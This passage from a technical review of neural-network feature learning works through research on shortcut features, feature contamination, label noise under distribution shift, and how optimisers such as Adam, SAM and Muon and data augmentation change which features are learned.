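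LaBonte and Muthukumar divide each hidden unit's weights into a signal part that helps with XOR, a spurious part, and two parts that help with neither XOR nor the spurious feature. Training then has three phases.

- **Phase Ia** is very short. In each hidden unit, the sign of the spurious weight comes to match the sign of the unit's output weight, so that every unit uses the shortcut in the direction that is usually right.
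- **Phase Ib** is also short. The spurious weights grow exponentially. The signal weights can grow at a similar exponential rate, but they start with a push that is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of the phase, the network's prediction is nearly always the third number. Majority examples have positive margins, and minority examples have negative margins.
- **Phase II** takes up most of the training. The majority margins become large, so the spurious weights grow more slowly, and the signal weights almost stop growing.

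The network starts learning the signal late for the same reason that networks learn the slab coordinate slowly in the data of Shah and colleagues. Each label occurs with two opposite signal vectors, whose effects on a hidden unit's weights largely cancel at first. The signal weights can grow only through inputs near the unit's activation threshold, where the signal determines whether the unit is active. In Phase II, the spurious weight is so large that the third number almost always determines this instead. This hinders learning of the signal, in addition to the loss of gradient that causes gradient starvation.

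The main theorem compares this network with one trained on XOR without the shortcut. After about as many steps as the network without the shortcut would need to learn XOR, the network with the shortcut classifies nearly all majority examples correctly and nearly all minority examples incorrectly. The proof requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d as d grows, so the minority share must approach zero.

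Only the analysis of Phase II needs this condition. The proof that the shortcut dominates early also covers a constant minority share, such as 10%. With a constant share, however, the spurious weights eventually stop growing. The few minority examples keep large gradients because their margins are large and negative, and these gradients come to outweigh the small gradients from the many majority examples. The spurious weights then shrink, and the signal may be able to grow.

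LaBonte and Muthukumar have not proved what happens next for the full network. They simulated it with d = 100, ten hidden units and batches of 5,000 examples. When λ was large enough, several units began to learn XOR (at around step 500 in one run). The network split into signal and spurious subnetworks, so units with large signal weights had small spurious weights and vice versa. More units learned the signal as λ increased. In simulations with 50 units, the network eventually classified both groups correctly when λ was large, but the spurious subnetwork remained.

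They also derive a formula for a simplified version with a single hidden unit. The spurious weight first settles at √γ, where γ = log((1 − λ)/λ). The signal weight then grows exponentially at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)γ until it overtakes the spurious weight. For a signal weight that starts at 0.001, the formula gives these times:

| Minority share λ | Signal growth rate | Time until the signal overtakes |
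| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.40 | 18 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 571 |

In this calculation, the shortcut delays learning of the signal but does not prevent it. However, the formula assumes that one unit learns both features, whereas separate units learned them in the simulations. The formula is therefore better evidence of how the delay depends on λ than of how long a real network would take to learn the signal.

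If the subnetworks also form in larger networks, a network that fails on minority examples may still have learned the core feature. Last-layer retraining depends on the network having learned that feature, because it keeps the hidden units and fits only new output weights.

### Learning features that do not predict the label

The failures described so far all begin with a feature that predicts the label in training. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network can also fail because of features unrelated to the label. Each input in the paper's data is a sum of fixed, perpendicular feature vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficients of the core features always have the same sign as the label, so they identify it. The coefficients of the background features are random numbers between 0 and 1, independent of the label. At test time, the background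 coefficients lie between −1 and 0, and the core features do not change.

The background features are independent of the label, so they are noise in the sense used so far. But each one is a fixed pattern that appears throughout the data with an average size above zero, unlike the Gaussian noise in the two-patch data, which averages to zero and is different in every example.

ReLU activation causes the network to learn these patterns. Suppose a hidden unit has a positive output weight. When the unit is active on an example, that example pushes the unit's weights towards the input if its label is 1 and away from the input if its label is −1. Suppose also that every core and background feature has an average size of 0.5 and that the two labels are equally common.

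| Unit is active on | Average push towards a core feature | Average push towards a background feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both classes | 0.5 | 0 |
| Only the class with label 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If a unit is active on both classes, the two classes' updates to its background weights cancel. But as the unit learns core features, it becomes active mainly on one class, so the updates no longer cancel and the unit learns the background at the same rate as the core features. Zhang and colleagues call this feature contamination. It also happens in units that detect the opposite class, and it persists with weight decay.

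On the training distribution, the background does little harm. For example, suppose a network has two units with weights (1, 1) and (−1, 1) on one core feature and one background feature, and its output is the first unit's activation minus the second's. An input with label 1 and sizes (0.5, 0.5) gives activations of 1 and 0, so the output is 1. If the background changes to −0.5 and the core feature stays at 0.5, both activations are 0, so the network no longer responds to the core feature.

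The theorem for the full network shows that the expected loss approaches zero on the training distribution but stays at a roughly constant level after the shift. It doesn't give an error rate, because it uses the hinge loss, which is zero only if the margin is at least 1, so a high loss can come from outputs near zero as well as from wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the network learns almost nothing about the background if every ReLU is replaced with a linear activation, because each unit then responds to both classes and the background pushes cancel throughout.

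The researchers wanted to explain an experiment with teacher representations. The teachers were pretrained image models such as CLIP, which are unusually robust to distribution shift. For each teacher, they trained a student network with the same architecture from random weights. The student learned to reproduce the teacher's internal representation of each training image, without using labels. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's representations and tested it on ordinary and shifted images. The experiment covered six teachers and eight datasets.

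The students nearly matched their teachers on ordinary test images but were much less accurate on shifted ones. Zhang and colleagues measured robustness as how much more accurate a model is on shifted images than standard models with the same accuracy on ordinary images. On the five datasets related to ImageNet, the students closed only about half of the robustness gap between standard models and the teachers. They did even worse on DomainNet, which contains images in different styles, and iWildCam, which contains wildlife photographs.

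Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations can't explain the gap, because any that the teacher had learned should affect teacher and student similarly. This argument is plausible but not conclusive, because the student matched the teacher only on the training images, and many functions that agree on those images differ elsewhere. The student could therefore have learned a new shortcut for reproducing the teacher's representation. The experiment does show that training a network to reproduce a good representation is not enough to make it robust.

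Other measurements fit feature contamination more specifically. Units in the trained students responded more selectively to particular classes than units in random networks, and they became less selective on shifted images. When Zhang and colleagues added red borders to CIFAR-10 images independently of their labels, visualisations of a ResNet's features showed clear colour differences. In simulations, contamination also occurred with other activation functions and with optimisers that adapt their step sizes. These results don't show how much of the robustness gap contamination causes.

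The size of the effect probably depends on the kind of shift. In the theoretical model, all the background features reverse sign together. If only a few changed, they would reduce a unit's activation much less.

### Wrong labels and shifts in the noise

Memorised noise can also cause failure by itself. In the two-patch model, memorising wrong labels can be harmless because the memorised vectors nearly cancel on new examples. But this holds only if the new noise comes from the same distribution as the training noise.

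In the three-part dataset, the pure strategy that memorises 50 exceptions has a vector of noise weights with a length of about 1.4. The noise in a new example typically changes the output by about 0.14. If a shift moves each of the 10,000 noise coordinates by 0.1 in the direction opposite to its weight, the output falls by about 11, far more than either feature contributes. A shift of the same size with random signs would change the output by only about 0.14.

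Models with higher accuracy on the training distribution usually also have higher accuracy after a shift, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong training labels can reverse this pattern under such shifts. The core features can't account for a wrong label, so a model that fits it must put weight on irrelevant parts of the input, which they call nuisance features.

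For a linear classifier, the danger depends on the number k of nuisance coordinates with non-zero weights. Let these weights have sizes between τ and M, let γ measure how strongly the average shift pushes against them, and let σ be the spread of the shift in each coordinate. Let C be the largest output on any input that the classifier labels as positive, and suppose C is at most kτγ. The shift then changes the prediction on a positive input with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−Γ), where

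Γ = k(τγ − C/k)²/(2σ²M²).

Suppose all the nuisance weights have size 0.1, γ is 0.5, σ is 1 and C is 2. The guaranteed probability is about 22% with 50 nuisance coordinates and about 99% with 100. It rises because the coordinates' small effects add up in the same direction, while their random variation partly cancels.

More training data can lower accuracy after a shift when some of the labels are wrong. Sanyal and colleagues simulated data with one core feature and 299 nuisance features, and by default gave 20% of the training examples wrong labels. As the training set grew, accuracy rose on the original distribution but fell on the shifted one, because the classifier put weight on more nuisance features to fit the growing number of wrong labels. Without wrong labels, both accuracies rose.

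They also trained more than 400 image classifiers on satellite photographs in which the region was correlated with the label. Among these classifiers, the relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy turned negative only when they fitted noisy labels perfectly:

| Training labels | Fit to the training set | Relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Perfect | Positive |
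| With label noise | Perfect | Negative |
| With label noise | Imperfect | Positive, but weaker |

The comparison supports the claim that fitting the wrong labels causes the reversal. However, the label noise was severe (probability 0.5), and further experiments suggested that the reversal on the image data also needed a spurious correlation. The result on real images is therefore not only about irrelevant features.

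The direction of the shift is the main uncertainty. In the linear simulation, the relation was clearly negative when the shift was within 45 degrees of the most damaging direction, and it became positive as the angle approached 90 degrees. Sanyal and colleagues argue that an exact right angle is unlikely and a small deviation is enough. But in 300 dimensions, a random direction is usually within seven degrees of a right angle. The danger is greater if the shift and the weights have a common cause. This could be a spurious correlation, because reversing it shifts the data directly against weights the classifier has learned.

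The failures have different mechanisms, so different changes would prevent them. The table shows whether each model would still fail after long training with one change. The row for memorised exceptions is for the three-part dataset, and the last row is for the linear model.

| Cause of failure | New examples at every step | Spurious feature uncorrelated with the label | Linear activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
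| Memorised exceptions | No | No | Yes |
| Early shortcut in XOR data | Yes, if exceptions are rare enough | No | Yes, and the network can't learn XOR |
| Feature contamination | Yes | Yes, there is none | No |
| Wrong labels and a shift in the noise | No | Yes, there is none | Yes |

### Can simple features make a model more robust?

In the shortcut experiments, a shift in the simple feature harms performance. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues, 2023) reports what looks like the opposite: models are more robust to shifts in simple features than to shifts in complex ones.

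Their theory concerns predicting a number from two inputs, u and v. The correct prediction is f(u) + g(v), where f belongs to a simpler class of functions than g. The inputs may be correlated, and their distribution may change at test time, but the correct prediction for any pair of inputs stays the same. The model is the sum of this form with the smallest squared error.

A simple function takes fewer examples to estimate, so the model's error in f is usually much smaller than its total error. Simchowitz and colleagues use this to improve on the standard bound on excess test error. Let R be the model's excess error on the training distribution and R_f the part that comes from f. Let ν be the largest factor by which any combination of u and v becomes more common at test time, and ν_v the same factor for v alone. The standard bound is νR, and the new one is 2(νR_f + ν_v·R).

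For example, let R be 0.05 and R_f be 0.001. If some combinations of inputs become 20 times as common but no value of v becomes more than 1.5 times as common, the standard bound is 1 and the new bound is 0.19. The new bound is smaller because the large shift in u multiplies only the small error in f. When u and v are correlated, the model may not be able to separate the contributions of f and g exactly. The theorem therefore also assumes that g comes from a class flexible enough to compensate for this ambiguity.

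Simchowitz and colleagues tested the idea on neural networks. They called one feature simpler than another if a model could predict it, or solve a similar task involving it, with a lower test error. The results agreed with the theory in several settings:

- In CelebA, networks had to report whether a face had at least one of two attributes, or exactly one of them. Accuracy fell less when the share of bald people changed than when the share of people with big lips changed. Baldness was the easier attribute to predict.
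- In a robot simulation, a controller learned to push an object from 1,000 expert demonstrations. It coped better with more varied object masses, the simpler feature, than with more varied damping in the robot's joints.
- In Waterbirds, accuracy fell less when the mix of backgrounds changed than when the mix of bird types changed.

The Waterbirds result is the closest to the shortcut experiments, but bird type is also the label in Waterbirds, so changing the mix of bird types changes how common each class is. That alone can lower accuracy if the classifier is worse at one class. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the classifier ignores the background.

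The theory is also compatible with the shortcut results because it requires enough overlap between training and test data. If minority examples make up 10% of the training set and 90% of the test set, they become more common by a factor of 9, and the bound can still be useful. If they make up only 0.1% of the training set, the factor is 900. It is infinite in the main slab datasets and the joined images once the features separate, because the training data contain no exceptions. It is also infinite in the feature contamination model, where the shifted backgrounds never occur in training. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, the factor grows without limit as the minority share approaches zero.

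Overlap guarantees good performance after a shift only if the model also has a low excess error on the training distribution. In the three-part dataset, the factor is only 9 when the spurious feature's reliability falls from 90% to 10%, and the core feature gives the correct label before and after the shift. But 500 examples are too few to determine the weights on 10,000 noise coordinates, and a classifier that memorises the exceptions gets most new minority examples wrong. Its excess error is already high before the shift, so the bound doesn't guarantee good performance afterwards.

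The two lines of research also study different cases. Simchowitz and colleagues study how well a model copes with a shift after it has nearly learned the correct prediction. If the correct prediction does not depend on the simple feature, f is constant, and a model with enough varied data can learn this easily. The shortcut experiments study models that have not learned the correct prediction, because exceptions were missing or rare, or because the model memorised them. A simple feature can therefore be the easiest one to use correctly or the easiest one to misuse, depending on whether the data show its true role.

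## Do different optimisers learn different features?

An optimiser is the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the weights. Most of the results so far concern gradient descent or its stochastic version, SGD, both of which favour large features. Other optimisers rescale the gradient, so they may learn a different mix of features from the same data.

### Four update rules

The weights of one layer form a matrix W, and the gradient G of the loss is a matrix of the same shape. Let η be the step size, also called the learning rate.

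- **Gradient descent** subtracts ηG from W. A feature that is ten times as large in the gradient gets a step ten times as large.
- **Adam** keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. At the first step only the sign of each entry remains, so a weight with a small gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient.
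- **Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM)** first moves the weights a fixed distance ρ uphill, to W + ρG/‖G‖. It computes a new gradient there and applies it to the original weights. The uphill move undoes more of a large feature than of a small one.
- **Muon** averages past gradients too, but treats the average as a matrix. It splits the matrix into perpendicular components and gives them all the same size.

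Muon's components come from the singular value decomposition of the gradient. Each component pairs one input pattern with one output pattern, and its singular value is its size. Suppose the gradient is G = 10A + B, where A is the component for a large feature and B is the component for a small one. The singular values are 10 and 1, and Muon sets both to 1 by replacing G with A + B.

Adam can behave similarly, depending on how the features line up with individual weights. If each feature has its own weight, G has rows (10, 0) and (0, 1), and Adam's first step also makes the two features equal. If each feature is spread evenly over all four weights, G has rows (5.5, 4.5) and (4.5, 5.5), with the same singular values. Every entry is positive, so Adam's first step moves all four weights equally and contains none of the small feature.

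| First step | Large and small feature, one weight each | Large and small feature, spread over the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 |
| Adam | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0 |
| Muon | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

The table leaves out SAM because its step depends on the gradient at the second point, which G alone does not determine.

Muon can change the balance between features only in layers with several outputs. In a linear classifier with a single output, the weights form one row, which has only one singular value, so Muon steps in the same direction as gradient descent.

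### Adam and scattered noise

*Understanding the Generalization of Adam in Learning Neural Networks with Proper Regularization* (Zou, Cao and colleagues, 2021) gives a data model in which Adam fits the noise while gradient descent learns the signal. The noise part of each input contains a small amount of the signal with the wrong sign. When a filter responds strongly to the noise, this wrong-signed part can outweigh the true signal in the gradient. Adam behaves much like a rule that uses only the gradient's sign, so it then moves the signal weight in the wrong direction with a full-sized step. In the proof, filters for label 1 end up with a negative weight on the signal.

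The three-part dataset shows why Adam readily fits noise spread over many coordinates. The spurious feature 3s and the core feature 0.5y occupy one coordinate each, while the noise occupies 10,000. Under a sign-based step, a pattern's influence depends on the sum of its entries' absolute values, which is 3 for the spurious feature, 0.5 for the core feature and about 800 for one example's noise. The 500 training examples push each noise weight in different directions, so their effects partly cancel and the net influence of each example's noise is about 800/√500, or 36.

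The table compares one full-batch step of each optimiser from zero weights, with η = 1.

| After one step | Gradient descent | Adam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious feature's contribution | 3.6 | 3 |
| Core feature's contribution | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Help from a training example's own noise | 0.1 | 36 |
| Typical effect of noise on a new example | 0.02 | 10 |
| Training accuracy | 90% | almost 100% |
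| Test accuracy, s as in training | about 90% | about 61% |
| Test accuracy, s agrees with y 10% of the time | about 10% | about 42% |

Adam has reduced the spurious feature's advantage over the core feature from 29:1 to 6:1. But it has also memorised nearly the whole training set in one step, and the memorised noise outweighs both features on new examples. The smaller loss under the shift therefore doesn't show that Adam has found the core feature.

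This result depends on the choice of coordinates. If we randomly rotate the inputs, both features spread over all 10,002 coordinates and benefit from Adam's rule as much as the noise does. The spurious feature's advantage returns to 29 to 1, and test accuracy without a shift returns to about 90%. Gradient descent gives the same predictions before and after the rotation. Shah and colleagues rotated the inputs in their slab data, which may be one reason replacing SGD with Adam did not remove simplicity bias there.

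### SAM and the harder feature

SAM's designers wanted it to find flat minima, on the theory that these generalise better. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, propose another reason for its success: it suppresses features that the network has already learned well, so that the network can learn the others too.

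One synthetic dataset has four numbers per input. Two of them form an easy feature, whose classes a straight line can separate, and the other two place the input on one of two interlocking spirals. Either pair determines the label. The network computes a separate value for each pair, Φ_easy and Φ_hard, and outputs v_easy·Φ_easy + v_hard·Φ_hard. SGD learned the easy feature but represented the spiral poorly. A reduced form of SAM, which perturbs only v_easy and v_hard in the direction that increases the loss, learned both features, and its representation of the spiral improved as the perturbation size ρ increased.

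Suppose both output weights are 1, ρ is 0.5, and the gradient is ten times as large for v_easy as for v_hard. The uphill move then lowers v_easy to about 0.50 but v_hard only to about 0.95. This affects the next step in two ways.

- **Step size:** the gradient that reaches the earlier layers through a feature is proportional to that feature's output weight. The easy feature's effective step is therefore halved, while the hard feature's barely changes. In the spiral experiment it even increased, which can happen if the hard feature points the wrong way on the examples with the largest gradients.
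- **Example weights:** suppose the easy feature contributes 3 to an example's margin and the hard feature −1. The uphill move lowers the margin from 2 to about 0.56, and the example's weight in the gradient rises from 0.12 to 0.36. The network now has more reason to correct the hard feature on this example.

Springer and colleagues also trained networks with each of these effects alone. Each improved the spiral's representation by a similar amount, and together they matched the reduced form of SAM.

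They compare SAM's reweighting of examples to methods that give minority groups extra weight. The comparison holds only in part, because their measurements show that SAM gives less weight to examples that the easy feature fits poorly. If the easy feature is spurious, these are the minority examples. In the calculation above, the weight of an example with contributions of −3 and 1 would fall from 0.88 to 0.64. SAM's reweighting is therefore most useful when both features point to the right label and the network makes little use of one.

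On image data, Springer and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each network's final representation, using a balanced dataset in which the two features were uncorrelated. They called the feature that SGD represented better the easy feature. The table gives the mean errors over four runs.

| Dataset | Easy feature, SGD | Easy feature, SAM | Hard feature, SGD | Hard feature, SAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
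| CelebA | 10.9% | 8.7% | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Waterbirds | 11.7% | 7.8% | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR and MNIST, joined | 0.1% | 0.1% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, joined | 5.8% | 0.3% | 11.6% | 10.5% |

Models trained with SAM represented the hard feature better on all four datasets, although the gains on Waterbirds and Fashion-MNIST are within about one standard deviation across runs. On those two datasets the easy feature improved more than the hard one, so the results are as consistent with SAM improving features in general as with SAM balancing them.

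The hard feature was sometimes the spurious one rather than the core one. It was gender on CelebA and the background on Waterbirds, both spurious features in the tasks that Sagawa and colleagues studied. A better representation of the background helps only if a later step determines whether to use it. Consistent with this, Springer and colleagues report gains from retraining the last layer on data from the new task. Their measurements show which features a network could use, but not which ones its original classifier relies on.

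### Muon learns features at equal speed

SAM only reduces the advantage of large features, whereas Muon removes it from each step. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies the consequences in a two-layer linear network trained with squared error from very small weights. Its simplified version of Muon drops the running average and computes the decomposition exactly, instead of approximating it as Muon does in practice.

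Each feature has a target strength s, which is a singular value of the correlation between inputs and outputs. Under gradient descent, the learned strength a grows at the rate 2a(s − a). Under simplified Muon, a equals t² at training time t until it reaches s.

For two features with target strengths of 10 and 1, gradient descent learns the large feature first, while simplified Muon finishes the small one first. Starting from 0.001, gradient descent has learned the large feature completely by time 1 but less than 1% of the small one, which it learns at around time 5. Simplified Muon has learned all of the small feature by time 1 but only a tenth of the large one, which it completes at time √10, or about 3.2. The two time scales are not comparable, so only the order of learning can be compared.

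Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) proved an earlier version of this result for simplified Muon in *How Muon's spectral design benefits generalization*. They see it as an advantage because, on imbalanced data, an optimiser that follows the gradient's size neglects whatever is rare. Dragutinović and colleagues report that one of their datasets had a dominant spurious feature in 99% of its examples. All the optimisers eventually learned the task perfectly, but Muon learned it fastest.

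### A spurious pixel on handwritten digits

Dragutinović and colleagues then looked for data where equal learning would be harmful. They added one bright pixel to every MNIST training image, at a position that depended on the digit, so the pixel and the digit's shape both predicted the label perfectly. They tuned the learning rates and trained a small convolutional network with each optimiser. One test set had no added pixels. In another, each image had the pixel for a different digit, so the shape and the pixel predicted different labels.

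The SGD network relied on the shape alone for much longer. By the end of training, it followed the shape more often than the pixel on the conflicting images, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often. The SGD network's preference had stabilised after 100 passes through the data, so it was probably not just a slow stage of training. Adam could also do worse than SGD.

The ranking changed with the pixel's brightness. SGD reached a higher peak accuracy on images without the pixel when the pixel was dim, but Muon did better when it was bright enough. Muon's equal steps promote the weaker feature, which is the spurious pixel when it is dim and the shape when the pixel is bright. The same reversal appeared on the conflicting images when only 95% or 90% of the training images had the pixel.

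Linear classifiers trained on the last hidden layer could recover both features from either network. The optimisers had therefore changed how strongly the networks used each feature, rather than whether they had learned it. The linear theory doesn't fully explain this, because in that theory both optimisers reach the same solution and should differ only before training ends.

### Missing the shared rule

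In a second experiment, the feature that generalises is a structure shared across tasks. A network receives one of four numbers from one of seven input sources and must produce the matching vector at one of seven outputs. Each source encodes the numbers differently and each output has its own decoder, but all inputs pass through one shared linear layer. Training covers 14 of the 49 combinations of source and output. The other 35 test whether the network has learned a common code for the four numbers.

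Both SGD and simplified Muon drove the training loss to zero, but only the network trained with SGD solved combinations absent from the training data. A code shared across combinations helps on all of them, so it receives gradient from every combination and grows fastest under SGD. Muon cancels this advantage, so codes that help on only some combinations grow just as fast. The shared layer used about four directions in the SGD network, as many as the task needs, and many more in the Muon network.

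Equal learning may not be the only cause. Dragutinović and colleagues trained on small random batches, so some of the extra directions in the routing network could be amplified batch noise. In their linear experiments, simplified Muon kept taking full-sized steps along directions it had already learned, because it enlarges even a tiny random gradient. Repeating the experiment with full batches or a shrinking step size would help separate the two explanations.

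They found a similar failure in a small transformer, the architecture behind language models. It learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. After training, the SGD network could also count in steps of −2, but the networks trained with Muon, Adam and AdamW (Adam with a different form of weight decay) could not. SGD failed as well when the researchers switched to cross-entropy loss, added layer normalisation, or added the fully connected layers that transformers normally have, so the result is weak evidence about full-sized language models.

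### Muon on photographs and text

In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested larger models and reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained two image classifiers (a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, ViT-S) on ImageNet and two language models on web text. They then tested the classifiers on images with noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion, and the language models on text with typing errors. To measure transfer, they froze each classifier and trained a new last layer for tasks such as recognising flower species.

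Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. There are no language results for SGD because it does not train such models effectively.

| Model and test | SGD | Adam | Muon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, accuracy on corrupted images | 31.9% | 28.5% | 32.2% |
| ViT-S, accuracy on corrupted images | 49.2% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| ResNet-18, accuracy on flowers | 84.8% | 82.8% | 85.8% |
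| ViT-S, accuracy on flowers | 84.7% | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| GPT-2, perplexity on corrupted text | – | 39.7 | 37.9 |
| GPT-2 Medium, perplexity on corrupted text | – | 33.6 | 31.9 |

Muon had the best average in every row, and it also led on three other image datasets and after fine-tuning on three sets of instructions. Some margins were small. On the ResNet, Muon beat SGD by only 0.3 points on corrupted images, and SGD was slightly ahead on blur and digital distortion.

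Ruan and colleagues gave each optimiser the same training budget, so Muon's lead on corrupted data may partly reflect higher accuracy on clean data. Showing that Muon's features are themselves more robust would require comparing models that are equally accurate on clean data, much as Zhang and colleagues did with students and teachers.

Their theory uses a synthetic data model in which classes form groups, as dog breeds do. Each input has a part of size a that identifies the group and a part of size b that identifies the class. A linear classifier must separate both the groups and the classes within each group. ρ now stands for the strength of the first separation divided by that of the second. With n classes per group, ρ is √(1 + a²n/b²) for Muon and 1 + an/b for Adam. If a equals b and n is 24, ρ is 5 for Muon and 25 for Adam. Gradient descent also starts at 25, and its ratio stays above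 Muon's until the loss is extremely small.

All three optimisers favour the groups, but Muon does so least. Ruan and colleagues prove that, when there are many groups and classes, a smaller ratio gives a larger average margin at the same training loss. In this model, however, both parts of the input are core features and there is no noise, so more even learning can hardly do harm. If the class-specific part were spurious, such as a watermark that differed between breeds, Muon would rely on it relatively more than the other two would.

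### Reconciling the results on Muon

In all the experiments, Muon gives weak or narrowly useful patterns more influence than SGD does. Those patterns help at test time in some experiments but not in others.

| Strong feature in training | Weak feature in training | Shift | Better optimiser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious: bright pixel | Core: digit shape | Pixel removed | Muon |
| Core: digit shape | Spurious: dim pixel | Pixel removed | SGD |
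| Core: group of classes | Core: class within the group | Corruption hides some of the evidence | Muon, if the theory carries over to real images |
| Core: code shared by all sources | Codes for particular combinations | New combinations | SGD |

The two papers interpret the same measurement in opposite ways. Ruan and colleagues computed the effective rank of each model's representations, which is roughly the number of directions they use. In the vision transformer, the effective rank averaged over layers was 6.9 for Muon, 3.4 for SGD and 1.9 for Adam. They take Muon's higher rank as a sign of richer features. In the routing task, Dragutinović and colleagues take a high effective rank as a sign of memorisation. Both readings are plausible, because effective rank doesn't measure what the directions encode.

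The kind of shift also matters. Blur and typing errors weaken evidence without making it misleading, so a model that uses several sources of evidence can still rely on the others. When one of those sources is a pixel that indicates the wrong digit, it pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

Some of the apparent conflict also comes from different baselines. Dragutinović and colleagues mainly compare Muon with SGD, and Adam shared some of Muon's failures. Ruan and colleagues could use only Adam as the baseline for their language models. Muon could easily be better than Adam on text and worse than SGD on the routing task.

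Stopping time is harder to rule out. In the brightness experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues compared each network at the point where it did best on images without the pixel, which no one could identify without shifted data. Ruan and colleagues compared models after a fixed budget in their experiments and at equal training loss in their theorems. An optimiser that learns the features in a different order can look better under one of these stopping rules and worse under another.

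An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the contrast of the digit and the brightness of the pixel independently, and making each the core feature in turn. Researchers would train networks with SGD, Adam and Muon, save checkpoints throughout training, and compare the networks at equal training loss, at equal clean accuracy and at the end of training. They would test every checkpoint on blurred images and on images in which the spurious feature points to the wrong class.

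If the account in the table is right, Muon should do worse than SGD on the misleading images only when the spurious feature is the weaker one, and it should keep its advantage on blurred images when both optimisers reach the same accuracy on clean images. If the differences between optimisers disappear at equal training loss, stopping time explains most of them. Testing the ImageNet models on misleading pictures, whose texture and shape belong to different classes, would show whether the pixel result extends to photographs.

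### Large learning rates and preconditioning

Any such comparison must choose a learning rate for each optimiser, and the learning rate can change which features a model learns. For example, a linear classifier can be trained on the three-part dataset, without its noise coordinates, by gradient descent with a learning rate of 10. The first step raises the spurious feature's contribution to 36, so the minority examples are badly misclassified. Their gradients therefore stay close to full size, and each of the next four steps lowers the spurious contribution by about 9 and raises the core contribution by 0.25.

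After five large steps, the core feature contributes 2.25 and the spurious feature almost nothing. Very small steps over the same total training time would leave the contributions at about 1.6 and 1.4. But the sixth large step raises the spurious contribution back to 6.8, and the classifier is wrong on the minority again. Large steps help reliably only if the step size later shrinks. They also help only if there are minority examples, because without them the ratio of 36 to 1 from the gradient starvation example holds at any step size.

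Preconditioning means multiplying the gradient by a matrix before each step, usually to even out differences in size between directions. Adam's division by past gradients is a simple form of it, and Ruan and colleagues cite work that treats Muon's rule as another form. A stronger form uses the inverse of the average of x·xᵀ, which corrects for the features' sizes and the correlation between them. On the same noise-free data, a single step with this preconditioner gives the spurious feature no weight, and the classifier labels every example correctly before and after the shift.

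The correction fails when the 10,000 noise coordinates are restored. The 500 training examples do not determine the matrix in most directions. Even when the step is restricted to the directions they do determine, it enlarges each example's own noise along with the core feature. The classifier then points in the same direction as the max-margin classifier, which memorises the exceptions and misclassifies nearly every new minority example.

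## How do augmentation and self-supervised training bring out weak features?

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, which changes the gradient that the optimiser uses. Even random cropping, which shifts an image's contents by up to four pixels, can improve a classifier's accuracy by 5% to 10%. The usual explanations are that the copies enlarge the training set or teach the network to ignore changes such as shifts. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) proposes a third explanation, that augmentation changes how much each feature contributes to the gradient and therefore which features the network learns.

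### Rare features and large noise

Shen and colleagues distinguish three types of feature, using pictures of cows as their example.

- **Easy to learn and good:** the feature is accurate and contributes a lot to the gradient. If most cows in the training set face right, the shape of a right-facing cow is such a feature.
- **Hard to learn and good:** the feature is accurate but contributes little, usually because it is rare. Here this is the shape of a left-facing cow.
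- **Easy to learn and bad:** the feature is inaccurate but contributes a lot. The grass behind the cows is one example, and large noise in a single picture is another.

In this report's terms, these are strong core features, weak core features, and a mixture of strong spurious features and noise. Flipping half the pictures strengthens the weak feature by making left-facing and right-facing cows equally common. Blurring black-and-white pictures weakens the grass feature because it removes fine texture but keeps the cow's outline.

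The data model is a variant of multi-view data in which each example contains only one of K perpendicular features. Feature k has length 1 and appears in a share ρₖ of the n training examples. One patch holds the feature multiplied by the label, and another holds Gaussian noise of length about s. The remaining patches can contain small traces of features that point to the wrong label. The network's activation is proportional to z^q for small positive inputs z, with q at least 3.

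As in the two-patch model, the outcome depends on whether the signal or the noise takes off first. Ignoring constants, feature k takes off at time 1/ρₖ and each example's noise at time n/s^q. The network therefore learns the feature before it memorises the examples if n·ρₖ > s^q. This is the earlier threshold n·SNR^q, except that only the examples containing the feature count towards n.

In the model, augmentation makes K versions of each example, one with each feature. It also shuffles the coordinates of the noise, so each version effectively has a new noise vector. For example, with 1,000 examples, s = 5, q = 3, and three features that appear in 900, 50 and 50 of the examples, the take-off times are as follows.

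| Pattern | Original data | Augmented data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common feature | 1.1 | 3 |
| Each rare feature | 20 | 3 |
| Noise in one example | 8 | 24 |

On the original data, the network memorises the 100 examples with rare features before it can learn those features. Augmentation makes the network learn the rare features sooner. It also makes the network fit the noise later, because each noise vector now appears in one of 3,000 examples instead of one of 1,000.

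Shen and colleagues prove this for very high-dimensional data in which one feature is common and the others are rare enough to fall below the threshold. Without augmentation, the network has learned only the common feature when it first fits every training example with a clear margin. It can only guess on examples with rare features, so its test error is at least about half their share of the data, or about 5% in the example above. With augmentation, the network learns all K features and its test error approaches zero as the dimension grows. It also stays accurate when the frequencies of the features shift, whereas the error without augmentation would be about 45% if rare features made up 90% of the test set.

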